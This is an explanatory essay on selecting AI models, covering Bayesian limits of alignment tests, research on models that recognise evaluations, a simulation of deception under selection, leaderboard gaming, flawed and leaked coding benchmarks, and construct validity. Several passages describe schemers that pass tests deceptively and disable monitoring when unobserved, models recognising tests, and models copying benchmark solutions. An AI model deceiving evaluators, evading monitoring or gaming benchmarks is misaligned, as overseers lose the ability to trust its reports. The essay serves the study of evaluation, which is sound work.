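Suppose a developer has a list of ideas for training an aligned model, and a randomly chosen idea has a 10% chance of producing one. Aligned models pass a test 90% of the time, and misaligned ones pass it 10% of the time. Out of 1,000 models, 90 of the 100 aligned ones pass, and so do 90 of the 900 misaligned ones. A model that passes is therefore 50% likely to be aligned. The AI safety researcher Matt MacDermott used these numbers in 2025 to argue that rejecting models that fail a test is very different from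 training models to pass it.

If the developer instead adds a penalty for failing the test to the training loss, the result depends on how easily training can make a misaligned model pass without aligning it. MacDermott supposes that every misaligned model that fails has weights very close to those of a misaligned model that passes. Training can then remove the penalty by changing the weights slightly, leaving the model misaligned. Almost every model passes, and the share of aligned models among them may be no higher than the original 10%.

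The 10% figure is a guess about how training would go, but the 50% figure follows from Bayes' rule. In terms of odds,

$$\frac{P(\text{aligned} \mid \text{pass})}{P(\text{misaligned} \mid \text{pass})} = \frac{P(\text{aligned})}{P(\text{misaligned})} \times \frac{P(\text{pass} \mid \text{aligned})}{P(\text{pass} \mid \text{misaligned})}.$$

The odds before the test are 1 to 9, and an aligned model is nine times as likely to pass, so the odds afterwards are even. Other tests and starting shares give very different results:

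| Aligned before testing | Test | Aligned among those that pass | Models trained for each pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | One test, passed by 90% of aligned and 10% of misaligned models | 50% | 5.6 |
| 10% | Two such tests with independent errors | 90% | 11 |
| 10% | Two such tests with identical errors | 50% | 5.6 |
| 1% | One test, passed by 90% of aligned and 45% of misaligned models | 2% | 2.2 |

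If the two tests' errors are independent, a misaligned model that passes one test has a 10% chance of passing the other. Tests that share a judge model or a style of prompt are unlikely to be this independent. If misaligned models that pass the first test have a 50% chance of passing the second, a model that passes both is 64% likely to be aligned. MacDermott concedes that rejecting models that fail achieves very little when aligned models are rare and the test is weak, as in the last row of the table.

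The calculation also assumes that each candidate's chance of being aligned is independent of the others', but checkpoints from one run may well all be aligned or all be misaligned. Suppose ten checkpoints have a 10% chance of all being aligned and are otherwise all misaligned, and that the test's errors are independent from one checkpoint to the next. If they are all misaligned, there is a 65% chance that at least one passes. If a team tests them until one passes and ignores the failures, the model it selects is only 15% likely to be aligned. If the team tests all ten and only one passes, it should conclude that the whole run is almost certainly misaligned.

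### Pass marks, top scores and second attempts

In MacDermott's setup, the developer accepts any model that passes the test. Keeping the top scorer instead can be better or worse, depending on what kind of model gets the very highest scores.

Suppose the scores of aligned and misaligned models follow two bell curves with the same spread, and 90% of the aligned models and 10% of the misaligned ones reach the pass mark. A score exactly at the pass mark is equally likely under both curves, so a model that barely passes still has only the 10% chance of being aligned that it had before the test. A model that scores as well as the average aligned one has a 75% chance. In this case a higher score is always stronger evidence of alignment, and recording only pass or fail loses some of that evidence.

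Now suppose that 10 of the 900 misaligned models have near-perfect scores, perhaps because the test questions were in their training data, and that the total number of misaligned models that pass is still 90. A randomly chosen model that passes is still 50% likely to be aligned, and has less than a 6% chance of being one of those ten. But if the developer takes the top scorer from 100 candidates, the chance of getting one of those ten is 63%. As with best-of-n sampling, taking the maximum from a large pool tends to select the models whose scores most overstate their quality. This is a reason to use an alignment test as a minimum that every candidate must reach, and to choose among the models that pass by some other measure.

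Most developers would respond to a failed test by looking at what went wrong and changing the training, rather than discarding the model and trying another idea at random. A change that fixes the cause will make more of the next candidates aligned, but one that only fixes the answers that failed the test will let more misaligned candidates pass. Suppose that after several rounds half of the misaligned candidates pass, instead of 10%, while the share of aligned candidates hasn't changed. A model that passes is then only 17% likely to be aligned. To bring that likelihood back to 50%, the changes would have to raise the share of aligned candidates before testing from 10% to about 36%.

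Dropping training methods whose models often fail an alignment test is probably safer than adjusting one method until its models pass. If some methods are better than others, dropping those that often fail raises the share of aligned candidates without fitting the training to particular test questions. But it also favours any method whose misaligned models happen to do well on the test.

### The case for training on some tests

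Developers already train on proxies for alignment, such as human preferences and judge models' ratings. This has probably made current models more helpful and less harmful, so there can't be a general rule against it. Critics of MacDermott's argument point out that his comparison leaves out the possibility that training on a test produces more aligned models in the first place. Training on a test also makes the test less informative, so whether it helps overall depends on which effect is larger.

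The timing of the training may also matter. A model early in training may be unable to pass a test by deception, so rewarding good answers at that stage could shape its aims, whereas a more capable model might learn to give the right answers without changing them. Cost may matter too, since in MacDermott's example a developer would have to train five or six models to get one that passes. A company that can afford only one large run may have to do whatever gives that run the best chance.

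Some supporters of training on proxies add that using many different ones would make evasion harder. If each proxy misses different misbehaviour, training may more easily produce an aligned model than a misaligned one that satisfies them all. This is plausible, but a developer cannot check whether it has worked by reusing the same proxies, because any remaining misbehaviour is the kind those proxies miss. The developer needs at least one held-out test whose errors overlap as little as possible with those of the training proxies.

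The persona-vector results fit either view. Training OLMo-3 on pairs of preferred and rejected answers weakened the effect of adding the vectors for cruelty and sycophancy. But vectors from early in pretraining still affected the finished model, so it could still show these traits. A model may need to represent cruelty to recognise it or write a villain, so this doesn't mean the model was hiding the traits.

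### Different motives behind the same score

Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris proposed the *behavioral selection model* in 2025 to predict what motives an AI system will end up with. It describes behaviour as the product of *cognitive patterns*, internal tendencies that lead to certain actions. Training strengthens the patterns whose actions earn reward, and developers release the models that behave well. The patterns most likely to influence a released model are therefore those whose actions during training and testing caused them to be selected.

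Several different patterns can meet this condition. A *fitness-seeker* wants reward, or wants to be selected, for its own sake. A *schemer* has some other long-term goal and behaves well because it will have more power to pursue that goal after release. A *kludge* is a collection of narrower aims that happened to work in training, such as making software tests pass or pleasing the user. A model with the values its developers intended could also behave this way, provided training rewarded what they wanted.

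If an aligned model and a schemer are equally likely to pass a test, the last factor in the odds formula is 1, and the result is no evidence of which one the developer has. A longer test of the same kind would reduce noise, but the problem is underspecification, since models with different motives can produce the same results. The differences would appear only later. A schemer might disable its monitoring once it could get away with it. A fitness-seeker might manipulate whatever measure its users relied on. A kludge would be less likely to carry out a long plan but might behave oddly in unfamiliar situations.

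The behavioral selection model shows that equal scores are possible, but not how common schemers are. It also leaves out how an AI system might change its aims by reflecting on them, and how aims might develop through contact between systems after release. Real candidates may not score exactly the same, since a schemer has to keep working out what its testers want to see and could make mistakes.

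A tester could try to tell the motives apart by creating a situation in which they lead to different actions, such as an apparent chance to switch off monitoring without being seen. This works only if the model believes the situation is real.

### Tests that models can recognise

In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured how well 12 models could tell tests from real use. They used 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real conversations and coding sessions. They asked each model several questions about a transcript, such as whether its main purpose was to get something done or to evaluate a model. They calculated the chance that a model would rate a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one. Guessing would give 0.5, and the models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. In each of the three commercial model families they tested, the newest model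 scored highest.

These figures don't show how often a model recognises a test when nobody asks. Li and colleagues treat them as an upper limit on that rate, though they note that a model could answer their questions dishonestly. The real transcripts came from public collections, which may differ from a company's private traffic. The results also depended on which model had written the transcripts. Every model that judged them rated conversations written by Claude models as more like real use.

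*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an outside evaluator that declined to give a verdict on a frontier model's alignment because the model's responses so often included statements that it was being tested. Researchers have also found that some models misbehave more when they are less aware of being tested.

In MacDermott's example, suppose 60% of misaligned models recognise the test and always pass it, while the other 40% pass one time in ten. Then 64% of misaligned models pass, and a model that passes is only 14% likely to be aligned. Adding a second test that the same 60% would recognise leaves the figure at about 13%, even if its other errors are independent of the first test's. A test that looked more like real use would help more. If the most capable candidates are also the best at recognising tests, choosing by capability first would make the alignment test less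 informative.

Recognising a test can also make a model look worse than it is. Li and colleagues point out that a model might behave badly in a simulation because it has worked out that its actions there will have no consequences. Baek, Li and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* that a model may also infer that a safety researcher is looking for misbehaviour and provide it, much as a sycophantic model tells an ordinary user what they want to hear.

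To test this idea, they wrote pairs of passages in the style of an AI researcher and of an ordinary user, attached programming questions, and asked models whether they were in a test. Even when told they were in real use, the models answered that they were in a test in 15% to 55% of cases. The researcher's style raised the rate by 13 to 27 percentage points. Baek and colleagues argue that a schemer that still suspected a test would behave well, so misbehaviour in such conditions needs another explanation. But the experiment measured only whether the models thought they were in a test, not whether they misbehaved when they thought so. A schemer might also trust the instructions over its suspicions.

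They then looked at internal features of GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model, as it processed answers another model had written under monitored and unmonitored conditions. Features related to ratings were more active for the monitored answers (0.07 versus 0.04), while those related to getting caught hardly changed (0.15 versus 0.14). This fits a concern with pleasing the raters, but the evidence is weak because the difference in the ratings features was about the size of the standard errors and GPT-OSS-20B was only reading the answers. Amplifying either kind of feature improved the model's ability to detect tests by a similar amount, so this method couldn't separate sycophancy from scheming.

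The most direct evidence comes from fine-tuning four models to be more sycophantic. This made them more sensitive to signs of a test, although the effect in one model could have been due to chance. Measures of misalignment rose by less than 5 percentage points. Baek and colleagues say that their results don't rule out scheming, and it seems safest to conclude only that a failed test has more than one possible explanation.

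Someone choosing among models can therefore reject aligned models as well as accept misaligned ones. If only 50% of aligned models pass the test in MacDermott's original example, because the others misbehave to please the researcher, the chance that a passing model is aligned falls from 50% to 36%, and the developer discards half of the aligned models. These failures aren't entirely false alarms, though, because a model that misbehaves to please a researcher may also do so to please a user.

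### A simulation of repeated selection

When each release builds on the last, flaws that pass the alignment test can accumulate. *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence* (Eicher, 2026) explores this with a simulated population of models, each with a fixed number of "beliefs". Each belief has one value for how much it helps on the alignment test and another for how much good or harm it does in the world. A belief is "deceptive" if it helps on the test but does harm. Models with higher test scores are more likely to be copied into the next generation.

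In the simplest version, the two numbers follow bell curves centred on zero, with a correlation of ρ. Before any selection, the expected share of deceptive beliefs is

$$\frac{1}{4} - \frac{\arcsin \rho}{2\pi}.$$

This is 25% when ρ is 0, about 17% when it is 0.5, 10% when it is 0.8, and zero when it is 1. Selection can raise the share, because it favours every belief that helps on the test, including harmful ones. When ρ was 0, the average share after repeated selection was 35%. The share can't go much beyond 50% in that case, because half of the beliefs that help on the test are harmless.

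Eicher then drew the beliefs from three clusters instead. On average, benign and deceptive beliefs helped equally on the test, and neutral ones helped less. When the deceptive cluster supplied 10% of the available beliefs, the deceptive share in the final population averaged 32%. When it supplied half, the final share was 55%. The rise from 10% to 32% probably overstates the real increase, because the 10% counts only beliefs from the deceptive cluster, while the 32% counts every belief that helps on the test and does harm, including some from the neutral cluster.

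In the simplest version, stronger selection barely changed the final deceptive share, which ranged from 19% to 21%. Most of the effect came from how closely test results matched real value. Stronger selection mattered more when Eicher let new beliefs enter each generation at random, which is closer to what happens when developers fine-tune an earlier model. Test scores then rose much higher, while the average real value fell slightly.

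Eicher also tried several ways to reduce deception. Gradually making the test a better guide to real value cut the deceptive share by 4.4 percentage points but lowered test scores. On its own, repeatedly adding questions aimed at common deceptive beliefs lowered the population's real value. Combining both changes with random new beliefs worked best, cutting the deceptive share by 8.7 points and raising real value without a clear change in test scores. Eicher compared this combination only with the unmodified simulation, so it isn't clear whether all three parts are necessary.

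The simulation used no language models. Eicher built the deceptive cluster into it, and the beliefs in that cluster involve no intention to deceive. The simulation also adds up beliefs independently, whereas a single dangerous tendency in a real model could outweigh many harmless ones. The results illustrate how a test that can't tell flaws from virtues will preserve both, but the percentages don't estimate how deceptive real models will become.

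## Choosing by public leaderboards

A developer choosing a release candidate can test every version itself, but customers choosing among finished models mostly see scores from others. These scores often appear on a *leaderboard*, a public table that ranks models by a shared test. The best-known leaderboard for chatbots is Chatbot Arena, which opened in 2023 and is now called Arena. In each comparison, called a battle, a visitor types a prompt and votes for the better of two anonymous answers or declares a tie.

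### How votes become a rating

The simplest score would be the share of battles a model wins, but that share depends on how strong its opponents are. The Arena uses the *Bradley–Terry model* instead. This gives each model *i* a strength $\pi_i$ and sets the probability that *i* beats *j* at

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{\pi_i}{\pi_i + \pi_j}.$$

A program finds the strengths that make the recorded votes most probable. If A beats B in 60% of battles, A's strength is 1.5 times B's. If B also beats C in 60%, A is 2.25 times as strong as C and should win 69% of their battles, even if voters have never compared the two.

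The published rating is the logarithm of the strength, scaled as in chess so that a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one:

| Lead in rating points | 10 | 20 | 50 | 100 | 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected share of battles won | 51.4% | 52.9% | 57.1% | 64.0% | 76.0% |

Ratings are also noisy. If a model faces evenly matched opponents with well-established ratings and there are no ties, the standard error of its rating after *k* votes is about 347/√*k* points, or 11 points after 1,000 votes and 6.3 after 3,000.

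### Many private entries, one public score

If a developer enters several versions privately and publishes only the best, the winner's curse inflates the published rating. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) investigated how often this happened. They combined records of 2 million battles, covering 243 models from 42 developers between January 2024 and April 2025. Most of the researchers worked at Cohere, which enters its own models in the Arena.

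"The Leaderboard Illusion" identified 27 private variants from Meta in a sample of Chatbot Arena battles collected from January to March 2025. All 27 appeared in March, shortly before Meta released Llama 4. Meta had another 16 on the Arena's separate leaderboard for images. Google had 10 on the main leaderboard, and academic laboratories had none.

The researchers then simulated a developer whose variants had an average rating of 1200. Trying 20 variants and keeping the best raised the expected score by about 50 points. (A summary box in the same paper gives an inconsistent figure of about 100 points for only ten variants.) LMArena's operators objected in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the researchers had chosen the spread among the variants arbitrarily. They put the real effect at about 11 points after 50 variants and 3,000 votes, and said it would shrink towards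 zero as new votes came in.

Much of this disagreement is about whether to count real differences between variants or only luck. If 50 variants are equally good and each gets 3,000 votes, luck should put the best about 14 points above the average, which is close to LMArena's figure. For the best of 20 to score 50 points above the average, the variants' scores need a standard deviation of about 27 points, far more than chance would produce with 3,000 votes each. Roughly 95% of the winner's lead would then reflect a real preference among Arena voters. LMArena argues that any sizeable gain has to come from a better model, and that helping developers find their best model is good.

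This is a fair reply to the concern about luck. Competitors who entered only one version can still object, but customers who share Arena voters' preferences get a better model. Customers with different preferences may not, because if voters reward flattery, for example, the winner will tend to be more flattering than the average variant, however many votes each received.

Singh and colleagues also tried the strategy on the real Arena. They entered two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B, a Cohere model, without telling the operators. One scored 1069 and the other 1052, with four other models between them. LMArena replied that the difference was ordinary noise because the confidence intervals, about 20 points either way, overlapped. That is correct, but a developer who can hide the lower score still benefits from the noise. If these are the usual 95% intervals, two identical entries would differ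 by about 12 points on average, and publishing only the higher score would gain the developer about 6.

Two versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B, both finalists for release, scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models between them. That gap is a little over twice its standard error, so some of it is probably real. But the paper describes these scores as the highest and lowest that the two versions obtained, so the typical gap may have been smaller.

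Singh and colleagues also called private testing an undisclosed privilege for a few companies. LMArena answered that its rules had been public since March 2024, that any developer could enter variants if there was capacity, and that it had tested nine unreleased models, including image models, for Cohere in 2025.

The researchers wanted the Arena to publish every private variant's score and limit how many a developer could test at once, perhaps to three. The policy in the Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, last updated in April 2026, includes neither. Developers may still test several variants, with no fixed limit, and receive the results privately. But if a developer releases a model after testing it anonymously, the Arena now marks the model's score as preliminary until enough new votes come in. It also keeps a public list of retired models.

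Collecting new votes after picking the top-scoring variant reduces the inflation in its score, by an amount that depends on whether the site also counts the old votes. If 27 equally good variants each received 3,000 votes, luck would inflate the top score by about 13 points. Adding 2,000 new votes to the old ones would reduce the inflation to about 8 points, while using only the new votes would remove it.

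### Training on Arena data

Developers get data as well as scores from private entries, because the Arena shares conversations from these tests with them. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI's models had received 20.4% of all Arena data and Google's 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models together had received 29.7%. Old prompts help developers prepare for new ones, partly because some prompts repeat. Of the prompts that Cohere received through the Arena in December 2024, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January.

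To estimate how much such data helps, the researchers fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model three times, changing only the share of training examples that came from Arena battles. They tested each version on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult Arena prompts, using a judge model to compare its answers with those of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They also tested each version on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge.

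| Share of examples from the Arena | 0% | 30% | 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate on ArenaHard | 23.5% | 42.7% | 49.9% |
| Accuracy on MMLU | 66.5% | 64.4% | 65.9% |

If human votes matched the judge model's verdicts, the rise from 23.5% to 49.9% would equal a gain of about 200 rating points. LMArena objected that ArenaHard has a fixed set of questions and no human votes, so the experiment can't show a gain on the Arena itself. Singh and colleagues cite a 98.6% correlation between ArenaHard and the Arena, but that correlation is across existing models. Training on Arena data might still raise a model's scores from the judge model more than its scores from human voters.

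They take the flat MMLU results as a sign that the model had learned to do well on the Arena without becoming better in general. That may be right, but MMLU is a multiple-choice test, and a model could become much better at answering open-ended questions without scoring higher on it. A test on real users' prompts from outside the Arena would have been more informative.

### The Llama 4 Maverick entry

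When Meta released Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025, a Maverick model ranked second on the Arena. According to The Verge's *Meta got caught gaming AI benchmarks* (2025), it was not the model Meta had released. LMArena said in a statement, which the programmer Simon Willison (2025) quotes, that Meta should have made it clearer that the entry, "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental", was a version customised to appeal to human voters. Meta had partly disclosed this in its announcement, which Willison also quotes, by crediting the rating of 1417 to "an experimental chat version".

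LMArena published more than 2,000 of the battles and added the downloadable Maverick to the leaderboard. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) reported that the experimental version wrote longer answers with more formatting and emoticons. A week after the launch, the downloadable version ranked 32nd. It was still a respectable model, ranking 15th of 101 models at its release on an index that combines many benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Llama 4 Maverick*.

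Meta denied artificially boosting its scores. Yann LeCun, its departing chief AI scientist, later told the Financial Times that the results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team used different models for different benchmarks, according to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*.

Under the Arena's current rules, a developer that shows a model on the leaderboard before its public release must confirm in writing that the public version will be identical. If the two differ, the Arena removes the model until it can test the public version.

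### Other people's prompts

Even a precise rating of the exact model a customer would use can lead to a bad choice, because the rating averages over whatever Arena visitors happen to ask. In one released sample of 33,000 conversations, dozens of questions mentioned *Star Trek* and none mentioned Chaucer. Singh and colleagues point out that visitors tend to be software developers and that prompts can't exceed 12,000 characters, which rules out many long documents.

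The Bradley–Terry model gives each AI model a single strength score, so it can't represent one that beats a rival on some tasks and loses to it on others. In one simulation, model B beats model D 90% of the time on one kind of task and 20% on another. B wins 76% of the battles if 80% of prompts are of the first kind, but only 34% if 20% are. A customer with mostly the second kind of task should choose D, even if B is far ahead on the leaderboard.

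This also makes it risky to compare an old model with a new one. In the simulation, prompts shifted from the first kind of task to the second, and removing D halfway through changed the final ranking of the four models. On the real Arena, the share of prompts in languages other than English rose from 23.9% in April 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025. Of the 243 public models, 205 had almost stopped appearing in battles, though the site listed only 47 as retired. The ratings of those 205 models depend mostly on what people asked while the models were active.

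### Faulty questions and leaked answers

Automatically marked benchmarks don't depend on voters' tastes, but the marking can be wrong. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 software repairs from public Python projects. The model receives a bug report and the code, and its repair must pass tests that it can't see. When OpenAI assembled the set in 2024, three experts reviewed each problem.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a second review, in which at least six software engineers examined each of 138 problems that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of the problems. In 35.5%, the tests required details that a correct repair didn't need. For example, one test looked for a function called `get_annotation`, a name that wasn't in the bug report. In another 18.8%, the tests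 checked for things the model hadn't been asked to do, such as fixing two other bugs.

These flawed problems make up about 16% of the benchmark. If no model could pass any of them fairly, the highest fair score would be about 84%. The best published score was already 80.9%, so the benchmark could measure little further improvement.

Models could also succeed unfairly. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could each reproduce details of some original bug reports or repairs, which they must have seen in training. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. These were worth 6.2 percentage points, about as much as the best published score had risen in the previous six months. This makes a lead of a few points near the top hard to interpret, though it doesn't prove that leaked answers caused the rise. Models 40 points apart would probably keep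 their order on a fair test.

OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation after auditing that benchmark too. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, a review by AI agents and a researcher classed 200 of the 731 public tasks (27.4%) as broken, while software engineers classed 249 (34.1%) as broken. A separate audit in a LessWrong post, *SWE-bench Pro is even worse*, estimated that 15% to 24% of tasks were unsolvable. OpenAI's figures are higher partly because they include tasks with tests so incomplete that an unfinished repair can pass.

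The best pass rate on SWE-bench Pro had reached 80.3%. If 27.4% of the tasks are broken, only 72.6% are sound, so at least 7.7 points of that score came from broken tasks. By the engineers' count, it was at least 14.4 points. The model may have benefited from incomplete tests, guessed what the tests required, or been exposed to the original repairs. Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

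### One model, two scores

A score also depends on the *harness*, the software around the model during a test. The harness determines which tools the model can use, what it can remember from one step to the next, and what happens when a conversation gets too long.

ARC-AGI-3 tests whether a model can work out the rules of unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions. On the day OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, the foundation that runs the benchmark published results from two harnesses. With the Standard harness, which is the same for every developer, a model keeps only the notes it chooses to carry forward. The Provider Adapter uses OpenAI's own features to preserve the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condense long conversations. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives these scores for each level of reasoning effort:

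| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra scored higher with no reasoning effort in the Provider Adapter than with maximum effort in the Standard harness. The 99.9% run also cost less than the 62.7% run, about $19,000 compared with $26,000.

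OpenAI had described the likely reason about five weeks earlier in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The benchmark's official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and deleted the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. The model therefore had to work out the game again each turn. Keeping the reasoning and summarising old messages raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%.

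Both of Astra's scores are useful. The Standard harness gives the fairer comparison between developers, while the Provider Adapter is closer to how OpenAI's own products run the model. But comparing a score from one with a score from the other is a mistake. Many reports compared Astra's 99.9% from the Provider Adapter with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% from the Standard harness. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the proper comparison is 62.7% against 7.8%, both from the Standard harness, and acknowledges that the site had made the same mistake.

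Even a fair comparison in one harness may not hold in another. The Next Web reports that Claude Opus 5 went from scoring 30.2% to clearing every level when run in a harness built by Nvidia. A customer with a good harness of their own could therefore find that Astra's 32-point lead over Opus 5 in the Standard harness matters little for their work.

Developers also choose which settings to report. OpenAI's launch post for Astra gave each model's highest score at any reasoning effort. In *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, Forlini (2026) compared archived copies of the post and found that several figures had changed after publication. On a mathematics benchmark where Astra scored 97.6%, the figure for Anthropic's Fable 5.1 went from 87.8% to 78% and then to 83%, so Astra's lead went from about 10 points to 20 and then to 15. OpenAI told Forlini that most evaluations vary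 by a few points with the exact checkpoint, harness and run. OpenAI was also reconsidering GPT-5.6 Sol's cybersecurity score, which had changed from 5.5% to 11.5%, because customers couldn't buy the reasoning level behind the higher figure.

### What a customer can check

The easiest thing to check is whether the model on the leaderboard is the one on sale. It may not be if its entry includes a word such as "experimental" or "preliminary", or lists a reasoning level that the developer doesn't offer.

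Customers will find it harder to learn how many variants the developer tried, because the Arena doesn't publish private results. They can ask the developer, or allow for the likely effect of luck. With 3,000 votes per variant, luck adds about 10 points to the highest score among ten equally good variants, and about 16 among a hundred. With 1,000 votes per variant, the figures are about 17 and 28. A lead of 100 points is unlikely to be luck alone, though it could still reflect a style that voters like and the customer's users don't.

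For any benchmark, the customer should also find out which harness, tools and reasoning effort produced the score, and what the run cost. If the customer can't use the developer's harness, a score from a plain harness is probably the better guide.

Customers still need to try the models on their own tasks. A leaderboard can supply a shortlist of two or three. The customer then runs each model on real examples of the work, in the software they plan to use, and has someone who knows the work compare the answers without seeing which model wrote them. With 200 tasks and no ties, the standard error on the share of wins is about 3.5 percentage points, so 200 tasks are just enough to detect a preference of 57% to 43%, equivalent to 50 Arena points. The tasks should stay private so that the answers don't end up in a later model's training data.

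Detecting a difference equivalent to 10 Arena points would take about 4,800 tasks. Few customers need to detect a difference that small, since the better model would win only about 51 comparisons in 100. If a test of 200 tasks doesn't show which of two models is better, the customer can reasonably choose the cheaper one.

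## What measurement theory and ethics say against a single scale of "best"

A customer who compares two models on 200 of their own tasks still has to decide what makes one answer better than another. Whoever designs a benchmark or leaderboard makes that decision for other people. Measurement theory, which psychologists developed for tests of traits such as anxiety and intelligence, can help check whether a score measures the quality it is named after. Ethics raises the further possibility that "best" is not a single scale, even if every measurement is accurate.

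### Whether a score measures what its name says

Helpfulness is what psychologists call a *construct*, a quality that people can't observe directly and must infer from things they can observe. *Construct validity* is the degree to which a test measures the construct it is supposed to measure. Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl set out the idea in 1955, arguing that psychologists should check whether an anxiety score, for example, relates to other observations as a theory of anxiety predicts. Samuel Messick later included the consequences of using a score in judging its validity. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) brings these traditions together for computer scientists and stresses that validity is a matter of degree.

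Suppose a company measures "helpfulness" by showing raters two answers to each of 1,000 prompts, one from a candidate model and one from the current model. The score is the share of prompts on which the raters prefer the candidate's answer.

*Content validity* is the degree to which a score covers all of the quality it is meant to measure and nothing else. The company first has to define "helpful", because doing what users ask can conflict with serving their interests, for instance when someone wants help with an angry resignation letter. It then has to collect observations that fit that definition. A rater who sees one answer can't tell whether the model would be useful throughout a week-long project. If the company averages the ratings, it also assumes that an excellent poem can make up for a wrong dose of medicine.

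A score has *convergent validity* if it agrees with other measures of the same quality, such as specialists' ratings or users' success at finishing a task. It has *discriminant validity* if it does not agree unexpectedly with measures of other qualities. If the helpfulness score correlates at 0.8 with answer length, the company may mostly be measuring length.

*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) expresses both ideas with a latent factor model. In its simplest form, each score is

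$$x_j = \lambda_j f + e_j,$$

where *f* is the underlying quality, $e_j$ is error and, if *x* and *f* both have a standard deviation of 1, $\lambda_j$ is the correlation between them. Two scores with unrelated errors then correlate at $\lambda_1\lambda_2$. If each correlates at 0.8 with real helpfulness, they should correlate at 0.64 with each other.

Two scores can also agree because they share a method. Suppose two scores correlate at only 0.4 with real helpfulness but at 0.7 with the preferences of a judge model that both use. If those preferences are unrelated to helpfulness, the scores correlate with each other at 0.4² + 0.7² = 0.65, so they look as good as the first pair. Jacobs and Wallach similarly warn that two programs that predict whether defendants will commit further crimes may agree because both use arrests as a record of crimes.

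*Predictive validity* is how well a score predicts related outcomes that it leaves out, such as how often users have to repeat a question. A held-out test doesn't establish this if it only applies the same scoring rule to new prompts.

*Consequential validity* concerns what happens when people use the score. If raters like long, confident answers and the company keeps the top-scoring model, users will get more to read and fewer warnings about uncertainty. Staff may also come to equate length with helpfulness. Messick treated such effects as part of validity. The education researcher James Popham objected in 1997 that they are important but separate from whether a test measures accurately. Under either definition, someone choosing a model needs to know both how accurate the score is and what effects its use has.

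### Evidence from benchmarks

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) examined how often benchmark makers deal with these problems. The team searched 46,114 papers from six leading conferences, and 29 experts reviewed the 445 that introduced a suitable language-model benchmark. 78.2% of these papers defined the quality they claimed to measure, but 47.8% of the definitions were contested. About 59% of the papers therefore had a contested definition or none. Only 53.4% gave evidence of construct validity, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

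About 39% of the benchmarks relied at least partly on questions that happened to be available. Bean and colleagues point out that exams taken without a calculator use numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so a model's score on these exams wouldn't predict its performance with larger numbers.

*The Benchmark Trap* (2026) cites this review in arguing that poor validity makes many benchmarks "largely useless". The review doesn't show that, because a benchmark can be valid even if the paper introducing it doesn't justify it. Bean and colleagues themselves judge GSM8K to be generally valid for grade-school mathematics, although its makers published no error analysis. They are more doubtful about it as a measure of logical reasoning. The review's percentages are also approximate, because agreement between two experts reviewing the same paper averaged only 0.52 on a scale where 1 is perfect and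 0 is chance.

In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, set aside eight benchmarks with unusable rankings, and grouped the rest by the quality each was meant to measure. Benchmarks for the same capability generally ranked the models in similar orders, but benchmarks for the same safety quality often didn't. For bias, refusal of harmful requests and detection of unsafe content, the correlations between pairs of benchmarks were often near zero or negative. This may mean that "bias" covers several qualities, in which case each benchmark could still measure one of them well. But a team that relied on a single bias benchmark might pick a model that did badly on another.

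BBQ, often the only bias benchmark that companies report for a new model, seems to measure reasoning as well. One of its questions says that Maria and John go to the gym together and asks who is strong. The correct answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A model might say "John" because of a stereotype or because it reasons poorly. In absolute value, BBQ accuracy's correlations with reasoning benchmarks were on average 0.15 higher than its correlations with other bias benchmarks (95% interval 0.07 to 0.23).

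Whether two benchmarks both used a judge model for scoring was a better predictor of the correlation between them than whether they claimed to measure the same quality. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) calls for evaluators to publish each model's result on each question, which would let researchers check for such problems in more detail.

Capability benchmarks come closer to a single scale. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, analysed 96 model configurations with scores on all twelve benchmarks from a public leaderboard. One component accounted for 79.4% of the variation, and the four benchmarks based on professional or agentic work formed no separate group. Three factors predicted a left-out work benchmark slightly better than one did, reducing the mean squared error by 0.037 on a scale where always guessing the average would give an error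 of about 1. With some prediction methods, one factor did better. Release date explained about half the variation in the main factor, so the apparent single scale is partly due to newer models tending to do better on everything.

### Health costs in place of health needs

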